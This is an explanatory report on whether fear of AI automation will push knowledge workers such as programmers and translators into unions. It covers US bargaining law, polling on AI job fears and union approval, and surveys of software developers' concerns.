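# Fear of AI automation and union organising among knowledge workers

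## Knowledge workers, unions and the claim that AI will bring them together

Knowledge workers, such as programmers, translators, reporters and lawyers, earn their living mainly through trained judgement, writing, design, analysis or code. A union is an organisation of workers that negotiates pay and conditions with an employer on behalf of a whole group. Most knowledge workers in the United States do not have unions. Teachers, screenwriters and many newspaper reporters do, but the great majority of programmers, accountants and lawyers do not. Generative AI (software that produces text, images and code on request) now does parts of the work that knowledge workers trained for, and some union officials, journalists and labour researchers expect they will join unions to protect themselves from this threat.

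By 2026 the idea was common in the American press. In July, in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, argued that "without a contract and without a union, you have no say." Tim Newman of the advocacy group TechEquity told Axios that high wages and perks had given technology workers an "illusion of protection", which layoffs were now destroying. In October the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported in *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) that AI and ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, were giving Silicon Valley's white-collar staff new reasons to unionise. Colletta (2026), in *AI is fueling union interest, but only 9% of orgs are ready*, made a similar point to personnel managers, drawing on research by Littler, a law firm that represents employers.

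Several of these people benefit if others believe them. Unions use the argument to recruit, and firms like Littler sell employers advice on how to respond to organising drives. They may still be right, but their claim combines several others, some of which depend on points of labour law that the news reports omit.

### What AI can do to a job

Suppose an agency used to pay a translator 12 cents a word to translate German contracts into English. It now runs each contract through a machine first and pays the translator 5 cents a word to correct the output.

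Exposure means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not an employer uses it or anyone loses a job. The translator's exposure was therefore already high before the agency changed anything. Deskilling means a change in a job that makes the worker's training count for less, though the job remains. This has happened to the translator, who still needs German, but whom the agency now pays for something closer to proofreading. Displacement means the loss of a job, or of paid work, because a machine does it. It happens if the agency finds that three people correcting can get through what eight people used to translate, and lets five go. Work intensification means a faster pace or more output from the same person, which the translators face if the agency raises the daily quota from 2,500 words to 7,000.

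An agency could do all of this in one year, but the remedies differ. A minimum rate for corrections addresses deskilling but doesn't help the five who have left, who needed severance pay or a promise of no layoffs. Under American law, a union is also in a much stronger position on rates and quotas than on whether the agency buys the software.

### How a union comes to exist

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector workers in the United States the right to form a union and bargain collectively. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces the Act. The NLRB's *Conduct Elections* describes the usual way to form a union.

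Suppose 100 designers at a games studio want a union. They sign cards authorising an established union to represent them, and once 30 have signed, the union can petition the NLRB for an election. The agency's staff try to get both sides to agree on a date and on the bargaining unit, the group of employees the union would represent. If they fail, the regional director holds a hearing and decides. The union wins if it gets a majority of the votes cast, so if 60 of the 100 designers vote, it needs 31. In October 2026, Law360's *New NLRB Challenge May Make Elections Tougher For Unions* reported a case challenging this rule. If the rule required a majority of the whole unit, the union would need 51. If it wins, the union becomes the exclusive representative of all 100 designers, including those who voted against it, and the employer breaks the law if it refuses to negotiate.

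An employer can also recognise a union voluntarily, without an election, once a majority of staff have signed cards. The Act does not require a secret ballot, as the Congressional Research Service points out. If the parties notify the NLRB and staff get 45 days to object, nobody can then challenge the union's status for at least six months after bargaining starts.

Employers sometimes break the law when fighting a union campaign, and the remedy is unsettled. Since 1969 the NLRB has been able to order an employer to bargain, even if the union has not won an election, when the union once had majority support and the misconduct was too serious for a fair rerun. The NLRB's 2023 *Cemex* decision extended this power to any violation that would void the election. National Law Review's *Cemex Under Pressure* (2026) describes two appeals court rulings on the new standard. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit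 rejected it in the case of a Kentucky distillery that had handed out raises and bottles of bourbon before a vote, which the union lost 45 to 14. In April the Ninth Circuit upheld the bargaining order against Cemex, but only under the 1969 standard. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member of the NLRB in August, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* expected the agency to start rethinking the union-friendly precedents of the Biden years. Organisers starting a campaign now would be unwise to rely on *Cemex*.

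Union recognition opens negotiations over a first collective agreement, the contract between union and employer. It does not itself raise pay or set rules about AI, and the Act sets no deadline for reaching an agreement.

Several other kinds of organisation look like unions from outside:

- A minority union has members but no majority and no recognition, so the employer may ignore it. The Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company began this way in 2021.
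- A professional association, such as the American Translators Association, certifies and trains its members and lobbies for the profession. It does not negotiate anyone's pay with an employer.
- A petition is a single act. The Act protects employees who sign one together about their working conditions, union or no union, but the employer need only read it.
- A works council, common in continental Europe, is a body that all the employees of a workplace elect, whether or not they belong to a union. Its powers come from statute and it cannot call a strike.

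### How many knowledge workers have one

Official American figures come from a household survey. They distinguish union members from the somewhat larger group whom unions represent, which adds people who work under a union contract without joining. For 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) gives these rates:

| Occupation | Members (%) | Represented (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 10.0 | 11.2 |
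| Education, training and library | 32.5 | 35.9 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Life, physical and social science | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Legal | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Architecture and engineering | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Business and financial operations | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.7 | 4.4 |

Axios and others also cite 1.1% for finance. The number is correct, but it covers everyone in the industry, including tellers and security guards as well as analysts. Unions represent 5.8% of people in business and financial occupations across all industries.

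The education figure makes knowledge workers as a class look more unionised than they are. Most schoolteachers work for local government, and unions represent 36.4% of public employees but 6.8% of private ones. In private educational services the rate is 15.7%. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, who include many translators, illustrators and writers.

The figures also do not yet show AI driving programmers into unions. Unions represented 291,000 computer and mathematical workers in 2024 and 285,000 in 2025, while the number of members rose from 228,000 to 239,000. Both changes are small for a survey of this size, and the October 2025 interviews are missing because of the government shutdown. The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-friendly think tank, tested how this gap affected the national total and found little difference: it estimated that representation rose by 439,000, compared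 with the published 463,000. Unions now represent 16.5 million workers nationally, the most in 16 years, but the share of workers who belong to a union has fallen from one in five in 1983 to one in ten.

### What the employer has to negotiate

The Act obliges a unionised employer to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The employer may not change these unilaterally, and the union may strike over them. Bargaining over other lawful subjects is optional. Either side may raise them, and the parties may include them in a contract, but neither may insist on them to the point of deadlock. So it matters a good deal whether bargaining over a decision to introduce AI is mandatory or optional, and two Supreme Court cases show the range of possible answers.

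In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company's decision to contract out maintenance work at its factory in Emeryville, California. In July 1959, four days before the maintenance workers' contract expired, the company told their union that it would give the work to an outside contractor and that negotiating a new contract was therefore pointless. The contractor had promised savings from a smaller workforce, lower benefits and less overtime. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the decision itself, and it upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay. It reasoned that the same work continued in the same plant, that the company invested no capital and only replaced one set of employees with another, and that bargaining was well suited to settling wages and staffing. The Court limited the ruling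 to that type of contracting out.

Seventeen years later, in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company had no duty to bargain over its decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. The company was losing money cleaning a Brooklyn nursing home, which refused to raise its weekly fee from $250 back to $500. The company ended the contract and gave about 35 cleaners, who had voted for a union that spring, three days' notice. It refused to discuss the matter. The Court reasoned that when a management decision has a substantial impact on jobs, bargaining is compulsory only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business, and that this kind of closure fails the test. The company still had to bargain over the effects of its decision. This "effects bargaining" covers matters such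 as severance pay, notice and transfers to other posts.

Neither case concerned a machine, and AI fits neither very well. A publisher that dismisses its staff translators and buys a machine-translation subscription still needs the same books translated, and the subscription may require almost no capital, as in *Fibreboard*. Yet no other workers take over the jobs, and management can describe the purchase as a change in the nature of the business. A law review article, *Subcontracting and the Duty to Bargain*, found that after *Fibreboard* many employers had to negotiate over subcontracting only when the decision depended on "labor costs". By that standard, an employer who justified AI by the salaries it saved would presumably have a greater duty to bargain than one who presented it as a new line of products. The translators' union has a much stronger claim to bargain over pay rates, quotas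 and severance than over the purchase itself.

Even on compulsory subjects, the duty is only to negotiate in good faith. Under the statute, this duty "does not compel either party to agree to a proposal", so a union's gains depend on the losses it can impose on the employer.

The Act does not cover some knowledge workers. It excludes independent contractors, such as freelance translators and illustrators, and supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. An employer and a union can spend months disputing whether a team leader at a software company is a supervisor. A programmer who directs only AI agents should not count as one, since the definition concerns authority over other employees. The courts also exclude managers who shape company policy, and in 1980 the Supreme Court put the full-time professors of Yeshiva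 University in that class because they in effect decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. Other professionals keep their rights under the Act, but the NLRB may not put them in a unit with nonprofessional staff unless most of the professionals vote for it.

In Britain, a union that an employer refuses to recognise can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can impose bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The resulting agreements are usually not legally enforceable. German unions tend to negotiate with employers' associations for a whole industry, while works councils handle changes inside the firm. A works council can block software that can monitor employees' performance until the employer and council agree or an arbitration panel rules. Since 2021, it has also been able to call in an AI expert at the employer's expense. For mass layoffs,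 however, German law makes a distinction similar to the one in American law. The employer must discuss the decision but need not reach agreement on it, whereas an arbitration panel can generally impose a compensation plan.

### The claim as six premises

All six of the following conditions must hold in a single workplace before AI can push the staff there into a union that protects them. The claim can therefore be true of a newsroom but not of a bank.

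1. Knowledge workers feel threatened by AI in their own jobs. A general worry about the economy is not enough, because someone who expects AI to hit other occupations has little reason to sign a card.
2. They blame employers' choices. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, insists that "harmful AI is not inevitable", and Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues likewise that employers could deploy AI in ways that benefit their staff. A programmer who puts job losses down to the technology itself, or to rival firms that will adopt it anyway, has nobody to bargain with.
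3. They prefer acting together to acting alone. The alternatives are real ones for well-paid people: they can retrain, change employers, or become the colleague who is best with the new tools.
4. They can gain recognition. This takes a majority, in jobs that the law covers, often against an employer with good lawyers.
5. They have the leverage to win terms, leverage being the cost that workers can impose on an employer by withholding work or consent. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) calls for "countervailing power" and points to safeguards that unions have already won. But this premise pulls against the first. The more of the translators' work a machine can do, the more they have to fear and the less a strike costs the agency.
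6. The terms hold as AI improves. A rule that a human must check every translation protects eight jobs while checking is slow, and perhaps one when it is quick.

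## What opinion polls show about AI and jobs

In June 2026, 73% of Americans said they were worried about the increasing use of AI, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). In September, Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete. The two figures are compatible because the second covers only workers and their fears for their own jobs. A retired teacher who dislikes chatbots counts towards the 73%, and she may also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but she has no job to lose and no employer to bargain with. The claim that AI will bring knowledge workers into unions depends on people who fear for their own jobs, and they are much less common than people who dislike AI or expect it to destroy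 jobs.

### Unease, forecasts and fear for one's own job

General unease about AI is widespread, though its measured size depends on which answers a poll offers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 73% in a poll by Reuters and Ipsos the same month. Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Another 9% were more excited than concerned.

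Most Americans also expect AI to cut jobs across the economy. Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the share at 79% over the next 10. Gallup's figure is higher even though it covers a shorter period. Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and 14% did, which may explain part of the difference. Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) described an October survey of more than 7,300 adults in which positive answers on growth outnumbered negative ones by 10 points, while negative answers on job creation led by 30.

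Poll results vary most on people's fears for their own jobs. Reuters and Ipsos found that 53% of adults feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, about twice Gallup's 27%. Much of that gap could come from the word "household". If every household had two workers, each with an independent 27% chance of worrying about their own job, 47% of households (1 − 0.73 × 0.73) would contain at least one worried worker. Real households have fewer workers on average, and couples' worries are surely correlated, so this calculation overstates the effect. But it also leaves out cases that would raise the figure, such as a parent worrying about a son's job when the son does not.

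Gallup's question is narrower. Interviewers telephone employed people and ask whether they are worried about each of six things "happening to you, personally, in the near future", including their job becoming obsolete because of technology (Gallup, 2023). The 2026 sample had 507 workers (Gallup, 2026).

A separate and much larger Gallup survey covered 23,717 employees in February 2026, according to WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026). About 18% thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026). *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) gives roughly 19% for the same quarter, and adds that in most waves of the survey only 3% to 4% of workers called the loss very likely. Fewer people expect to lose their job within five years than worry about losing it in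 the near future, but people often worry about things they think improbable.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports one panel's answers to several kinds of question. In June and July, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. In February and March, 29% were worried that they could lose their job or see their hours reduced because of AI. Another 30% were not working, so about 41% of people who were working were worried. That is higher than Gallup's 27%, probably because Annenberg included reduced hours and let people say they were "somewhat" worried, while Gallup only let them choose between worried and not worried.

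| Survey | Who answered | Answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, June | All adults | Fear AI could put them or a household member out of work | 53 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Working adults | Worried about losing own job or hours to AI | 41 |
| Saad, August | Workers | Worried technology will make own job obsolete | 27 |
| LatestLY, February | Workers | Own job likely to go within five years | 18 |
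| Makridis, 2023 to early 2026 | Workers | Own job very likely to go within five years | 3–4 |

News reports sometimes confuse concern about AI's effect on the economy with people's concern about their own jobs. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) stated that about 70% of Americans were concerned that AI could replace their jobs. But the respondents were registered voters, many of them presumably retired, and the title of the accompanying chart refers to "AI Replacing Workers". Other pollsters get similar figures when they ask about the economy, and much lower ones when they ask people about their own jobs.

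None of the questions in the table covers deskilling, and only Annenberg's touches on conditions short of job loss. A translator who expects to keep her job at half the rate per word would truthfully tell Gallup that she is not worried about obsolescence. American unions have a firmer right to bargain over rates and quotas than over the purchase of software, so these polls probably miss some of the people whom a union could help most. A June survey by Ipsos (2026) for the advocacy group Groundwork came closer to measuring these concerns. Given two opposing statements, 67% chose the statement that AI makes work worse by destroying jobs and pushing people to produce more, and 30% chose the statement that it frees up time and helps with harder tasks. The first statement combines displacement with work intensification, so it is unclear which of them respondents had in mind.

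### How opinion has moved since 2017

| Year | Workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete, % (Gallup; 2025–26 Saad) | Adults more concerned than excited about AI, % (Pew Research Center) | Same, adults under 30, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13 | – | – |
| 2018 | 15 | – | – |
| 2019 | 17 | – | – |
| 2021 | 15 | 37 | 31 |
| 2022 | – | 38 | 29 |
| 2023 | 22 | 52 | 42 |
| 2024 | – | 51 | 39 |
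| 2025 | 20 | 50 | 47 |
| 2026 | 27 | 52 | 55 |

Both series jumped around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The wording of the concern question changed after 2021, but the 14-point jump came later, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Since then general concern has barely moved, except among adults under 30. Workers' fear for their own jobs stayed roughly level until 2025 and then rose by seven points in a year. With samples of about 500 workers, that rise is only just statistically significant. This fear has clearly doubled since 2017, even though Gallup's first question used the slightly broader phrase "obsolete or unnecessary".

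The 2023 increase matters most for knowledge workers because almost all of it came from college graduates, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. The share of graduates who worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while the share among other workers stayed at about 24%. Before ChatGPT, fear of automation was mostly found among people without degrees. The 2023 sample included only 239 graduates, but a twelve-point rise is too large to attribute to chance.

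By 2026, both graduates and other US workers were more worried about losing their jobs to technology. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian version of a wire story, reports that 29% of graduates and 25% of other workers were worried. It also reports that graduates were the more worried group in 2017, which seems inconsistent with Gallup's own account, so the wire service may have swapped the labels. Either way, the groups are four points apart, and the share of graduates who are worried has at least tripled since 2021.

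### Who is worried

Younger workers worry more about their own jobs, but those under 30 are not necessarily the most worried. In Gallup's 2026 survey, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 feared their jobs would become obsolete, compared with about one in five older workers. In Annenberg's spring survey, about 48% of working adults aged 30 to 49 were worried about their jobs or hours, compared with 33% of those under 30. The youngest adults were the most pessimistic about the country as a whole, with 69% expecting AI to harm employment.

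Democrats are more worried than Republicans, by 61% to 47% on the Reuters question about households and by 35% to 21% on Annenberg's question about people's own jobs. Reuters points out that Democrats attract more college graduates, but the household worry in its poll was fairly even across education levels, so education cannot explain much of the gap. The gap may be new, since 21% of workers in each party told Gallup in 2023 that they feared their jobs would become obsolete. It complicates organising because a bargaining unit includes everyone in the covered jobs, whatever their politics.

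Fear also varies by industry and education. CNBC (2026) found in May that AI made 37% of technology workers feel less secure in their jobs, compared with 25% of workers in finance and business services and 9% in construction and the skilled trades. The figure was 25% for college graduates and 16% for everyone else. If 37 of the 100 designers at a games studio felt this way, they could supply enough signatures to petition for a union election, but if everyone voted, they would need the support of colleagues with other grievances to win.

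Familiarity with AI does not seem to make workers less afraid of losing their jobs. Makridis found that people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to have this fear as people who used it a few times a month or year. Workers were also more afraid in occupations where AI can do more of the work, so headlines alone do not explain the fear. The difference between occupations began to widen in early 2026.

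Two other results from that study are less favourable to unions. When workers came to think their job was at risk, they became 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another one, an individual response that competes with organising. Employees who strongly agreed that they felt respected, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were also six to seven points less likely to report the fear. Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in this finding, though the pattern held when Makridis followed the same workers over time. If the finding is right, an employer can reduce this fear among some staff without giving up control over how it uses AI.

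Polls outside the United States have found similar worries. In Britain, half of adults were concerned about AI's impact on their job in August 2025, according to a Guardian report excerpted in *Polls* (2025), and their biggest worries were job losses and changes to terms and conditions. The British question covers changes to a job as well as its loss, which may explain why the result is closer to Annenberg's 41% than to Gallup's 27%.

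### Whether jobs have actually gone

Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reported Gallup data in which only 1% of laid-off American workers gave AI or automation as the reason they lost their jobs. Restructuring and the elimination of roles were common explanations. The true share is probably higher, since an employer can restructure because of AI without telling the people it dismisses, but it would have to be many times higher to match how many people fear losing a job to AI.

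Early research also found little effect on pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. It found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations two years after ChatGPT appeared, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

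The evidence on hiring is more worrying. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of more experienced workers in those occupations held steady or grew. This can be consistent with the Danish result, because a firm that stops recruiting junior programmers but keeps its senior ones may not change existing staff's pay or hours. Other causes, such as a correction after the pandemic hiring boom, could account for part of the American decline. Both datasets end before 2026, so neither can show whether the latest rise in fear follows a real change.

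Graduates have noticed a weaker job market. In March, Peck (2026) wrote in *College grads face job fears* that unemployment was relatively low but hiring had slowed. In a January Gallup poll, 27% of college graduates thought it was a good time to find a quality job, compared with 44% of people without a degree, the widest gap since 2001. Marken and Malek Ash (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* that two-thirds of employers now say AI has changed what they look for in entry-level workers, though this does not mean they hire fewer of them.

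On this evidence, people fear far greater job losses from AI than have been measured so far. That does not make the fear unreasonable, since the polls mostly ask about the future. But if AI mainly reduces hiring, unions will struggle to organise the people it harms most, because graduates who never get hired have no workplace to unionise, while existing employees, who can vote for a union, have lost less.

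### What people think of unions

Americans approve of unions more than they have for most of the past half-century. Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence* reports that 71% approved of them in August 2026, up from a low of 48% in 2009. Approval was 89% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 52% among Republicans. A record 47% of Americans wanted unions to have more influence, while 23% wanted them to have less.

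AI can hardly be the main reason for unions' high approval, which had already reached 71% in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of workers who feared obsolescence rose from 15% to 27%, while approval of unions rose only from 68% (in the yearly figures that the Economic Policy Institute reproduces) to 71%. The share of people who want stronger unions has grown from 43% to 47% since 2023, but the entire increase came from Democrats, who are also the party more worried about AI. This is suggestive evidence of a link at best, because Democrats had other reasons to want stronger unions in those years, and it would take an experiment to separate those reasons from worry about AI.

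Most Americans also sided with the workers in the 2023 Hollywood strikes, whose demands included limits on AI. Gallup found that August that 72% of Americans sympathised more with the television and film writers than with the studios, and 67% sympathised more with the actors. The strikes were also about pay, so these figures do not isolate opinion on AI. Respondents could also side with the strikers without risking their own jobs.

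Many people suspect that employers will keep the gains from AI. In the Ipsos survey for Groundwork, 51% thought workplace AI would benefit only or mostly business owners and executives, while 6% thought it would benefit only or mostly workers. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. These results give some support to the second premise, that workers blame employers' choices, although a person can believe that executives will profit from AI and still think its spread is inevitable.

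The most direct evidence on unions and AI comes from unions. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* describes a survey of 1,588 people that the AFL-CIO released in May 2026. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that more than 90% of working people favour protections from AI, and that they trust unions more than either political party or their employers to provide them. It also reports that 94% thought workers should know if AI is monitoring their work, but only 7% of those currently working said their employer had disclosed how or when it does so.

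The AFL-CIO was testing support for its own programme, and the items it tested, such as training, transparency and accountability, are easy to agree with when nobody mentions any drawbacks. A respondent who favours human oversight of dismissals might hesitate if it meant slower promotions or lower profits. The figures also vary between surveys. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* cites other polling, by the AFL-CIO and the progressive firm Data for Progress, in which 85% agreed that workers must know about AI monitoring. That is nine points lower on much the same proposition, though still a large majority.

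The trust result is more informative, because respondents had to compare institutions. But political parties are easy to outrank, and independents in the sample put employers second, ahead of both parties. Some of the people an organiser needs to persuade may therefore see their employer as a reasonable alternative to a union. Trusting unions to deal with AI is also different from wanting one at work, which would mean paying dues and perhaps going on strike.

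Strong public approval of unions has not translated into more organising in 2026. *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, compares the 71% approval figure with the firm's own count of union organising activity and finds that filings had been falling. Only 27% of Americans told Gallup in August that they thought unions would become stronger, down from 34% in 2023, while 39% expected them to weaken. Even among union members, more expected unions to weaken (45%) than to become stronger (33%).

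## What software developers believe AI threatens

Software developers took up generative AI earlier than most other knowledge workers. In CNBC's May poll, technology workers were also more likely than people in finance or the skilled trades to feel that AI had made their jobs less secure. Polls like this measure how many people are worried but show little about what worries them. The kind of worry matters for organising because a union can do much more about some threats than others.

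In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues asked 121 software professionals in 26 countries to describe how AI had made their work harder or their future less certain. Their paper and some earlier interviews illustrate seven threats, among them the displacement, deskilling and work intensification that the translators in the earlier example faced:

- Displacement can add to the work of those who stay. One participant had to take over data science work after layoffs that the participant put down to AI.
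- Deskilling worried one participant, who warned that developers who review code instead of writing it could become "unable to explain why something works the way it does".
- Work intensification followed when one developer's bosses assumed that everything now took less time and assigned more work with tighter deadlines.
- Entry routes close when employers stop hiring beginners, or give AI the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. One participant had noticed companies taking on fewer juniors.
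- Loss of pride in the craft affects people who keep their job and pay but no longer do the part of the work they valued. One developer feared that coding and problem solving would give way to reviewing AI's code all day.
- Monitoring means that the employer records how people work, which can include how much they use AI. De Souza Santos and colleagues mention "tokenmaxxing", in which employees increase their visible use of AI to look productive. They would have little reason to do this unless they thought someone was counting.
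- Workers train their replacement when a company uses their output or corrections to build a system that can do the same work. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Use AI for Everything*, quote a machine-learning engineer who worried that an AI tool could absorb a trading strategy and reproduce it for someone else. The engineer was thinking of competitors, not of losing a job, but the mechanism is the same.

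These studies cover monitoring and training a replacement much less than the other threats. The researchers mostly asked about productivity, skills and careers, so developers may care more about these two threats than the results suggest. Employees at Meta have campaigned against tracking. An American programmers' union could insist on negotiating over workloads, as the translators' union could over quotas, but it would find it harder to help juniors whom the company never hired. A contract can also do little to restore someone's pride in their work.

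### The first studies, 2023 to 2024

Early research found that most developers saw AI as an assistant rather than a rival. For *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues interviewed 16 professional developers between March and July 2023. All had started using tools such as ChatGPT within months of its release. Some thought the tools could replace certain roles, but they generally considered their own safe and worried more about entry-level jobs.

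Pan and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between April and August 2024. Seventeen saw AI as an assistant, and four acknowledged some worry that it could replace part of their work. At least two people therefore held both views. Five thought it better to embrace AI than to worry about it.

*Developers' Perceptions on the Impact of ChatGPT in Software Development* (Vaillant, de Almeida and colleagues, 2024), a larger online survey of 207 developers in 31 countries, found opinion more divided. While 43% thought ChatGPT might or certainly would lead to layoffs, 36% expected little or no effect. Yet 73% believed it could replace them in only a few tasks or none. National polls show a similar gap between what people expect for workers in general and for themselves. The developers surveyed were evenly split on the demand for programmers, with 23% expecting it to fall and 23% expecting it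 to rise. Those who expected layoffs were more likely to favour regulating AI, which suggests that some frightened developers look for collective remedies, though regulation is a different remedy from unionising.

*At What Cost?* (Guizani, Subasinghage et al., 2026) summarises two smaller surveys from this period, one of 39 Brazilian professionals and the other of 99 programmers. Most respondents in each saw no immediate threat to their jobs, but about half of the programmers were concerned about the future, especially for people in entry-level jobs.

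Some of the reasons developers had in 2024 for feeling safe from AI are now out of date. Vaillant and colleagues' respondents gave ChatGPT its lowest ratings for security, error handling and finding bugs, and complained that the free version had no information about recent software libraries. But Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that debugging is now one of the main uses of AI in development, at 61%.

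Some of Pan and colleagues' interviewees gave other reasons that have lasted longer. They argued that a human must make the final decision, and that someone has to understand the processes particular to each bank or telephone company. Developers still seem to keep AI away from the riskiest work. In the 2026 survey, only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on.

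Small samples like these can show that a worry exists and how it arises, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Even if Pan and colleagues had picked their 19 interviewees at random, a result of 17 out of 19 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 67% and 99%. They instead recruited through their own professional networks and accepted only people who had used AI tools, while Tabarsi and colleagues sought early adopters. Developers who disliked AI too much to use it could not be included, and those who had already lost their jobs were unlikely to be. The early studies therefore probably understated how many developers felt threatened, though the size of the error is unknown.

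### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Developers' expectations had not changed much by 2025. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November of that year for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. About 80% used generative AI regularly. Respondents expected it to redefine their roles rather than replace them, and were moderately concerned that the job market could shrink.

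The technostress study, which analysed answers collected up to the start of August 2026, is gloomier. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes and settled their disagreements. They identified six kinds of career concern, plus a group of people who saw AI as an opportunity. One person could be counted under several themes.

| Theme in answers about careers | Participants (of 121) |
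|---|---|
| Insecurity about whether software careers remain viable | 55 |
| Changes to developers' roles and responsibilities | 36 |
| Pressure to keep adapting or change direction | 31 |
| New pressures and expectations from employers | 25 |
| Uncertainty about which expertise will keep its value | 24 |
| Obstacles to entering the profession and progressing in it | 21 |
| AI as an opportunity rather than a threat | 29 |

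The difference between Pan and colleagues' four and De Souza Santos and colleagues' 55 does not show that fear soared. De Souza Santos and colleagues asked participants how, if at all, AI had created "concerns, uncertainty, or pressure" about their careers, which prompts people to think of some. Even then, 66 of the 121 did not express insecurity about the viability of a software career. The unusual sample also included 102 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and 16 from a single South American company. The researchers call their findings preliminary and do not generalise from them to the whole profession.

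The study is more informative about developers' daily work. When asked about difficult experiences with AI, 59 participants described extra work or heavier demands, and 63 said it made software harder to understand, control or maintain. Only 13 reported no difficulty. Much of the extra work was checking. One developer spent longer reviewing AI code that looked correct but had subtle errors than writing the feature from scratch would have taken. In response to a separate question, 22 participants described having less ownership of, or control over, their code, although they remained responsible if it failed.

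Guizani and colleagues call this checking "oversight labor" and argue that the usual measures of productivity rarely count it. Suppose a developer used to spend six hours writing a feature and now spends one hour generating it and four hours checking it. She has saved an hour. If her manager sees only the hour of generating and doubles her workload, she has ten hours of work where she used to have six. Her complaint is then about her manager's decision, which another manager could have made differently.

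These responses bear on the second premise, that workers blame employers' choices. Twenty-five participants mentioned employers' expectations when discussing their careers, and one said management wanted features "way faster because 'we have AI now'". A union could take up that complaint. But many other complaints were about the tools themselves, including conflicting suggestions, plausible-looking errors and constant updates. Developers may reasonably expect better software to fix those problems.

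### The Stack Overflow surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year, so its results are more useful for tracking change than unrelated studies. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows that the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Even as use grew, most respondents said AI did not threaten their job, though that share fell from 68% in 2024 to 64% in 2025.

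Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that developers' trust in AI tools was falling while use of the tools grew. Developers who do not trust a tool's output may see less risk that it will replace them, so the fall in trust could have limited their fear of automation for a time.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) found that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% a year earlier. But nearly half of all respondents trusted AI only when they could easily verify its output, and another 16% only for low-risk tasks. For now, those conditions protect jobs, because someone has to verify the output.

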